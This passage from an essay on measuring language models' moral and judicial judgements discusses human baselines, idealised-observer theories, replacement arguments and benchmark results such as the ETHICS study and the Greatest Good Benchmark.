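The experiment can't settle which it is, because it has no independently correct outcome. The judges' silence about the defendant's character is some evidence against the wisdom reading, since a judge who thought mercy was justified could have said so. But judges know that a legally irrelevant reason might embarrass them or get a decision overturned, so they may leave out reasons they would defend in private. The experiment clearly doesn't support the inference that departures from the law must be good because experienced judges make them. That inference is circular, because it assumes that the present decision-makers are the right standard.

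The results for judges are also less certain than the table suggests. With 31 judges split into two groups, chance could easily produce a difference of 30 points. The study could therefore have missed a fairly large effect of precedent, and the true effect of sympathy could be much smaller or larger than 45 points. Later experiments support the finding on precedent but not the one on sympathy. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions and no evidence that sympathy did. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, also found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries. The claim that GPT-4o follows precedent more closely than judges do is therefore safer than the claim that judges in general follow their sympathies.

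These results also show why one group of experts can't stand in for another. The students were highly trained in law, but studying them would have given a misleading picture of what judges do. In *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, Holste and Spamann (2025) argue that only highly realistic experiments, particularly ones with real judges, are likely to show how courts decide. The same caution applies to studies that compare a model with law students, or with people online playing the part of judges, and then draw conclusions about how the model would do in court.

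### When replacement is the question

Suppose a city is considering whether a model should replace the officials who decide applications for emergency housing. Out of every 100 people who qualify, the current officials refuse 12. A full investigation of each case shows that a well-rested official with enough time would refuse 5 and the model would refuse 9.

The relevant number for the officials is 12, because applicants' chances under the present system depend partly on how tired or rushed the official is and which official they happen to get. Comparing the model with the officials' best work, or with the average of several officials' opinions, would make it look worse than what it would replace. This replacement argument is a good one when the model takes over the same cases with the same information, the alternative is leaving things as they are, and there is a way to tell good decisions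 from bad ones that doesn't depend on the officials themselves.

The second condition often fails. If a second official reviewed every refusal and caught half of the mistakes, the officials would wrongly refuse 6 people instead of 12. The model would then be better than the current system but worse than an improvement the city could make without it. The present officials are too low a standard whenever a better option is available for a similar cost. The same review might also catch some of the model's mistakes, so the city should test both the officials and the model with a reviewer.

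Present decision-makers are also too low a standard if their performance is unacceptable. If officials wrongly refuse 30% of qualified applicants who speak poor English, a model that wrongly refuses 25% is an improvement, but both rates may be too high. The distribution of mistakes matters as well as their number, since a model can repeat the same error against the same group.

The official's first decision also may not be final. Applicants can appeal, managers can correct a harsh official, and courts can overturn a judge. A study that compares a model with a single official or judge leaves out these corrections. If appeals would continue once the model was in use, the comparison should include them for both the model and the official. If the city planned to save money by abolishing appeals, the model would have to match what officials and appeals achieve together.

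*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) shows how the argument can go wrong when researchers have no independent standard. Since nobody knows the correct sentence, the study used the average sentence given by a group of judges as a "conservative benchmark". Every model came closer to this average than the judges did. The study infers that the models are therefore closer to any plausible correct sentence, and suggests that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately than judges.

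There is some truth in this, because a model that always gave the judges' average sentence would avoid the noise in individual sentences. Let *b* be the distance between the judges' average and the correct sentence, *σ* the standard deviation of their sentences, and *e* the distance between the model's sentence and their average, with *b* and *e* positive if too harsh. Then the average squared errors are

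$$\text{judges: } b^2+\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{model: } (b+e)^2$$

If *e* is 0, the model's error can't be larger than the judges', whatever the correct sentence is. But the models in the study only came close to the judges' average, so the direction of the difference matters. Suppose the correct sentence is 3 years and the judges give 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. Their average squared error is 4 + 4, or 8. A model that gives 6 years is closer to the judges' average than most of the judges are, but its squared error is 9, because it is even harsher than the judges, who are already too harsh on average. A model that gives 4 years has a squared error of only 1. Measuring only closeness to the judges' average would rate these two models equally.

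For many value judgements, unlike the housing applications, no later investigation can reveal the correct answer. Comparing a model with the present decision-makers then shows only what would change if the model replaced them. In the war crimes experiment, replacing the judges with GPT-4o would probably have made the outcome depend more on precedent. If the effect of sympathy among those 31 judges is real, the change would also have removed the sympathetic defendant's advantage and helped the unsympathetic one. Whether that would make the court fairer depends on whether sympathy should have counted.

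## Can a model be measured against an idealised judge?

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that the ball costs 10 cents and 40 say 5 cents. The majority is wrong, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20. Scoring against the majority answer would give full marks to a system that predicts people's usual answer and none to a system that calculates the correct one.

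We can catch this mistake because anyone can check the sum. When a task has a known best answer, researchers can score both people and models against it. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compared models with 360 people on three psychology tasks. The models often did better than the people and came close to the best possible performance. We have no known best answer for the case of the nurse who opened a patient's letters. If we score a model on how well it predicts people's verdicts on her, it will score higher for reproducing any mistakes in those verdicts.

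Philosophers have tried to replace the missing answer key with the verdicts of an idealised judge. Most people could fail to meet this standard, and a model might come closer to it than they do.

### The dog in the suitcase

In *Despite “super-human” performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) showed that a model can score higher than people and still make mistakes that people rarely make. They used short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, each labelled "wrong" or "not wrong". Their prompt for OpenAI's GPT-3 included other labelled scenarios, most of which shared words with the one being judged. GPT-3 matched the labels 94.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for experienced crowdworkers.

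The crowdworkers had explained their answers, so the researchers could see why some answers differed from the labels. In 44.2% of these cases, the worker had made a different assumption about the scenario. One condemned someone for tossing their mother's book onto a bed, reasoning that people should treat others' belongings with respect. Another 10.9% were misclicks, as when a worker marked giving a baby a rattlesnake as "not wrong" but wrote, "This is criminal." Misreadings made up 7.2%. The researchers classed only 10.2% of the differing answers as simply wrong.

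In 59% of GPT-3's errors, no worker had disagreed with the label, so on about 3% of all the scenarios the model made an error that none of the workers made. It labelled packing a dog into a suitcase "not wrong" and hitting a piñata horse with a bat "wrong".

The dog and a misclick count as one error each in the accuracy score. By rough arithmetic, the workers would have scored 94.8% without their misclicks and misreadings, slightly above the model. GPT-3 was therefore "superhuman" only in comparison with workers whose misclicks and misreadings were counted as errors.

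The researchers could also change GPT-3's verdicts by rewording scenarios in ways that left people's verdicts largely the same. The model accepted drunk driving, for example, once the driver went home "extremely slowly and carefully". Because the researchers designed these rewordings to fool the model, the results don't show how often it would fail on ordinary ones. Later models also do much better. Albrecht, Kitanidis and colleagues reported in a follow-up to *The state of LLM ethical decision-making* that GPT-4 got most of the reworded scenarios right. But a score against people's labels still doesn't separate slips from bad judgement.

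### Descriptions of a good judge

The philosopher Roderick Firth described the best-known idealised judge in 1952. He argued that calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list the observer's six traits. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal stake, feels no emotion that could distort the verdict, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth didn't limit the observer's knowledge to the morally relevant facts, because selecting those facts would already require a view of what morality is.

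In the nurse's case, this observer would know that the patient had asked her to read the letters. The observer could imagine how both of them felt, would have no personal ties to anyone, and would give the same verdict on any other nurse who did the same thing.

John Rawls asked for much less in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), where he described "competent moral judges" who could be real people. They need normal intelligence, an average person's knowledge of the world, and the facts of the case. They must also look for reasons on both sides, be willing to change their minds, and try to allow for their own prejudices. They need to understand the interests at stake, either from experience or by imagining what those interests mean to the people who have them. Rawls didn't define competence by the conclusions a judge reaches, because he wanted to test moral principles against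 these judges' verdicts, and the test would be circular if he had picked the judges for accepting the principles.

For Rawls, a competent judge's verdict counts only if it is a "considered judgement". The judge must not gain or suffer from the decision, must have looked into the facts and heard everyone concerned, and must feel certain of the verdict. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, which rules out hypothetical cases. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases, including at other times. The judge must not have derived the verdict from an ethical principle, since that would bring back the circularity.

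Almost none of the human ratings in studies of language models would meet Rawls's conditions. Most concern invented scenarios, and the people who rate them rarely hear from anyone involved. Rawls also requires competent judges to agree, which excludes the cases on which baselines differ most. If competent judges disagreed about the nurse, his method would give no considered judgement for a model to match, however firmly each judge held their view.

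Full-information accounts start from a person's own desires. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the example of a thirsty person who stops wanting a drink on learning that it is poison. The information seems to have improved the person's desires. The philosopher Richard Brandt accordingly counted a desire as rational if it would survive vivid and repeated exposure to the relevant facts. Reviewing an article that criticises such accounts, Norlin (1995) summarises them as the view that what is good for you is roughly what your fully informed self would have you pursue.

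Full-information accounts describe what is good for one person, so they don't settle what is fair between people. A thief who knew everything about his victim might still want the money. To turn such an account into a standard for value judgements, researchers would have to add something like Firth's requirement that the judge has no personal stake.

### Software that corrects its user

Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor" that would perform some of the ideal observer's functions. It would learn a user's principles by asking questions, gather the relevant facts, and rank the options by how well they fit those principles. If someone cares about animal welfare, it might recommend a restaurant that buys no meat from intensive farms. Like Firth's observer, it would be consistent and unaffected by emotion, but it would take its values from the user.

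Two users could therefore get opposite advice about the same case, and both pieces of advice would be correct by this standard. A study could test whether a model applies a person's values better than that person does in a hurry, but not whether those values are any good. Giubilini and Savulescu recognise that their adviser would serve a psychopath as well as a saint, and they suggest that moral experts add basic limits, such as a ban on advising people to kill. Those experts would then decide part of what counts as a good judgement.

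In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) started from real people's judgements and proposed ways to correct them. Their example is a surgeon who has a few minutes at 3 a.m. to choose which patient gets a kidney. Researchers would first ask people which facts about patients should and shouldn't matter. They would then have people choose between patients when those facts favour different patients, and use machine learning to model how each person decides. Finally, they would run experiments to learn how to adjust the models for three sources of error.

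The researchers would measure the effect of ignorance by giving some participants more information than others and checking whether their choices changed. To test for confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine facts. Someone who gives a fact great weight only when there are nine may be overwhelmed. To address partiality, they would hide facts such as race, which most participants already agreed shouldn't count. A postcode could still reveal race, so they would also compare the chances of black and white patients who are otherwise alike.

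Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tested all of these methods, and they note that the test for confusion is ambiguous, because other facts can rightly change how much a fact matters. For example, having five children may favour a patient until we learn that he abused them. They claim only that an ideal observer's verdict would be evidence about what is right, and that it could still be mistaken.

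### Objections to idealised judges

Nobody can observe an idealised judge. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison objected that "nothing answers to the description of an ideal observer" that Firth gave. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that no human could fit that description, but think software could come closer. This doesn't help researchers test whether a model judges well, because they would first have to show that the software judges well.

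A better reply is that we can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection looks like. Raters who know that the patient asked the nurse to read the letters are better placed to judge than raters who don't. But more information doesn't always bring people closer to the fully informed verdict. The five raters' mean rose from 4.6 to 8.4 when they learned of the request. If they also learned that medication had confused the patient when making it, the mean might fall to 5. Their first mean would then be closer to the better-informed verdict than their second, although they knew less when they gave it.

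Different ideals may also give different verdicts. Firth's observer is dispassionate, but *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory* (Rankin, 2010) argues that an ideal moral reaction has to come from a passionate being, partly because passion gives people a reason to act. A dispassionate judge might excuse the nurse for reading the letters because no harm came of it, while a judge who felt the patient's embarrassment might not. Researchers don't need to choose between ideals that support the same verdict, but when the ideals disagree, a score against one of them mostly reflects which ideal the researchers picked.

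That choice already involves values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg reply that they correct people only by standards people already accept, since almost everyone criticises opponents for being ignorant, confused or biased. This works well when someone has misread a scenario, but less well for partiality, because people disagree about what counts as bias. In the kidney surveys, participants disagreed about whether a patient's criminal record or number of dependants should matter. Either including or leaving out these facts would favour one side of that dispute.

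Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raises a further difficulty for full-information accounts by asking how anyone could compare a religious life with a secular one, when each would make them a different person with different loves and hates. Someone who knows a life of faith only from descriptions seems to lack part of the information, and someone who has lived it may no longer see the secular life as an outsider would. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach "unworkable", in part because the limits it removes help shape how we value things at all.

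Rosati also doubts that a fully informed self would have any authority over us. She argues that these accounts identify a person with their present motives, although people can have ideals that conflict with those motives, as when a short-tempered man wishes he were patient. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals can also count as part of a person's motives.

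These doubts matter much more in some cases than in others. We can learn that a patient asked for a letter to be read aloud without comparing whole ways of living. But when a patient refuses a blood transfusion for religious reasons, people may disagree about the value of a religious life, and more facts about blood loss won't settle that disagreement.

### Adding facts

Researchers can still measure judgements after removing a particular fault. The simplest method is to give raters more facts, which removes errors due to missing information. This would probably have prevented many of the disagreements in Albrecht and colleagues' study, where different assumptions were the largest cause.

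For a fair comparison, the model should answer both the short and the full version of each case. Suppose a model had rated the nurse 8 on the short version, which leaves out the patient's request. That rating would be far from the original mean of 4.6 but close to the informed mean of 8.4. The model may have noticed a clue that the raters missed, or it may be lenient about everything. To tell these apart, researchers should include cases where the added fact makes the act look worse. In those cases, a merely lenient model's ratings of the short version would be further from the informed mean than from the original one.

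Informed raters keep any prejudice that didn't come from lacking the facts. Their ratings also depend on who selects the facts. A researcher who mentions the patient's request but not the medication will push the ratings up. To guard against this, researchers can have people with opposing views of a case each choose some of the facts. Long descriptions can also confuse raters, so it's worth checking whether they can recall the main facts before they rate the case.

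### Letting people discuss the case

Discussion can expose a reason someone overlooked, or an assumption only one person made. Hospitals have ethics committees partly for this purpose. But Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that committee members rarely have time to study all the information, and that meetings are often too short for everyone to explain their view. Members may also listen more to some colleagues than to others, or go along with the group.

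Discussion therefore does not remove any bias that the members share, and it can add new errors. It also makes their ratings less independent. If twelve people discuss the nurse together and all end up at 8, one persuasive speaker may have caused the agreement. Four separate groups of three would be more informative. If all four groups moved from different starting points to about 8, the arguments probably contributed to the agreement. If two groups ended at 8 and two at 3, discussion would have reduced the differences within the groups without settling the question.

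Researchers should record private ratings before and after the discussion, because a public verdict may hide dissent. If people exchange arguments for half an hour and the model answers at once, the comparison favours the people. Giving the model a summary of the arguments would make the comparison fairer, although the summary might leave out whatever persuaded the people.

### Removing order and framing effects

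A treatment that saves 200 of 600 people is the same as one that lets 400 of them die, but the wording can change how acceptable it seems. The order in which cases are presented can have a similar effect. Discussion and reflection may not prevent this, since order affected even philosophers who were asked to think carefully. Researchers can account for it by giving each version to half of the raters.

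Suppose 50% of people approve of an act when they read about it first, and 30% approve when they read about it after a more shocking one. Averaging the two gives 40%, which favours neither order. But that isn't necessarily what people would think if the order had no effect on them. The shocking case may have made them notice a real problem with the act, in which case 30% is closer. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would judge if they had seen both versions. This at least lets people decide for themselves whether the comparison taught them something.

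Balancing removes only the influences that researchers think to vary. If both versions give the offender a likeable name, the name will still affect the average. The model also needs to be tested on both versions, since a model tested on one wording could score worse than people only because their ratings are averaged over two.

### Using a moral theory as the answer key

Researchers can avoid human variation by working out the correct answers from a moral theory. Under utilitarianism, for instance, the right action is whichever produces the most well-being overall. These answers aren't distorted by misclicks, moods or order effects, but they reproduce any mistake in the theory.

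Using a moral theory as the idealised judge works only if the theory gives definite answers. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain, a utilitarian verdict requires information about how every option would affect everyone in the long run. Absolute rules are easier to apply, but Immanuel Kant's apparent ban on lying, even to save a friend from an assassin, gives verdicts that most people reject. W. D. Ross proposed seven duties that can override one another, such as keeping promises and not harming people. His theory is more plausible, but he didn't say how much weight each duty has, so two researchers could derive different answer keys from the same list.

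Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, compared 15 models with the public and with supporters of moral theories. They used the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, on which people rate from 1 to 7 how much they agree with each of nine statements. Five statements measure impartial beneficence, the view that we should promote everyone's good equally, even if it requires great personal sacrifice. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it. The other four measure support for instrumental harm, or harming some people to help a greater number. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would stop a bomb from killing hundreds.

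Each model rated every statement ten times under six versions of the instructions, some of which reversed the scale. The human averages come from an earlier survey of 282 people, most of whom had attended college. A survey of 15,420 people in Latin America found similar averages. The table shows some of the results.

| Who answered | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 3.65 | 3.31 |
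| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.01 | 2.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.58 | 3.22 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 6.14 | 2.42 |

Marraffini and colleagues conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm, a combination that matches neither the public's views nor any of the moral theories. Most of the models, including the larger ones, do reject instrumental harm, but the strong endorsement of beneficence comes mostly from smaller models. GPT-4's endorsement of beneficence was almost exactly at the public's average, and Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro were below it. All of the models tested are now old.

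The differences are also less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The tests treat each model's 240 or 300 answers on a scale as independent, but they are repeated answers to only four or five statements. The researchers got similar results from nine of the models with 90 new statements, but they had no human ratings of those, so the comparison with people still rests on the original nine statements.

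Each theory's position in this comparison is the average rating given by philosophers who support it. That average includes noise in their ratings and disagreements among them, so it isn't an answer key either. Under a strict utilitarian answer key, the correct rating for every statement about instrumental harm would presumably be 7, while under an absolute ban on harming innocent people it would be 1. GPT-4's average is 2.04 and the public's is 3.31, so GPT-4 would rank below the public on the first key and above it on the second.
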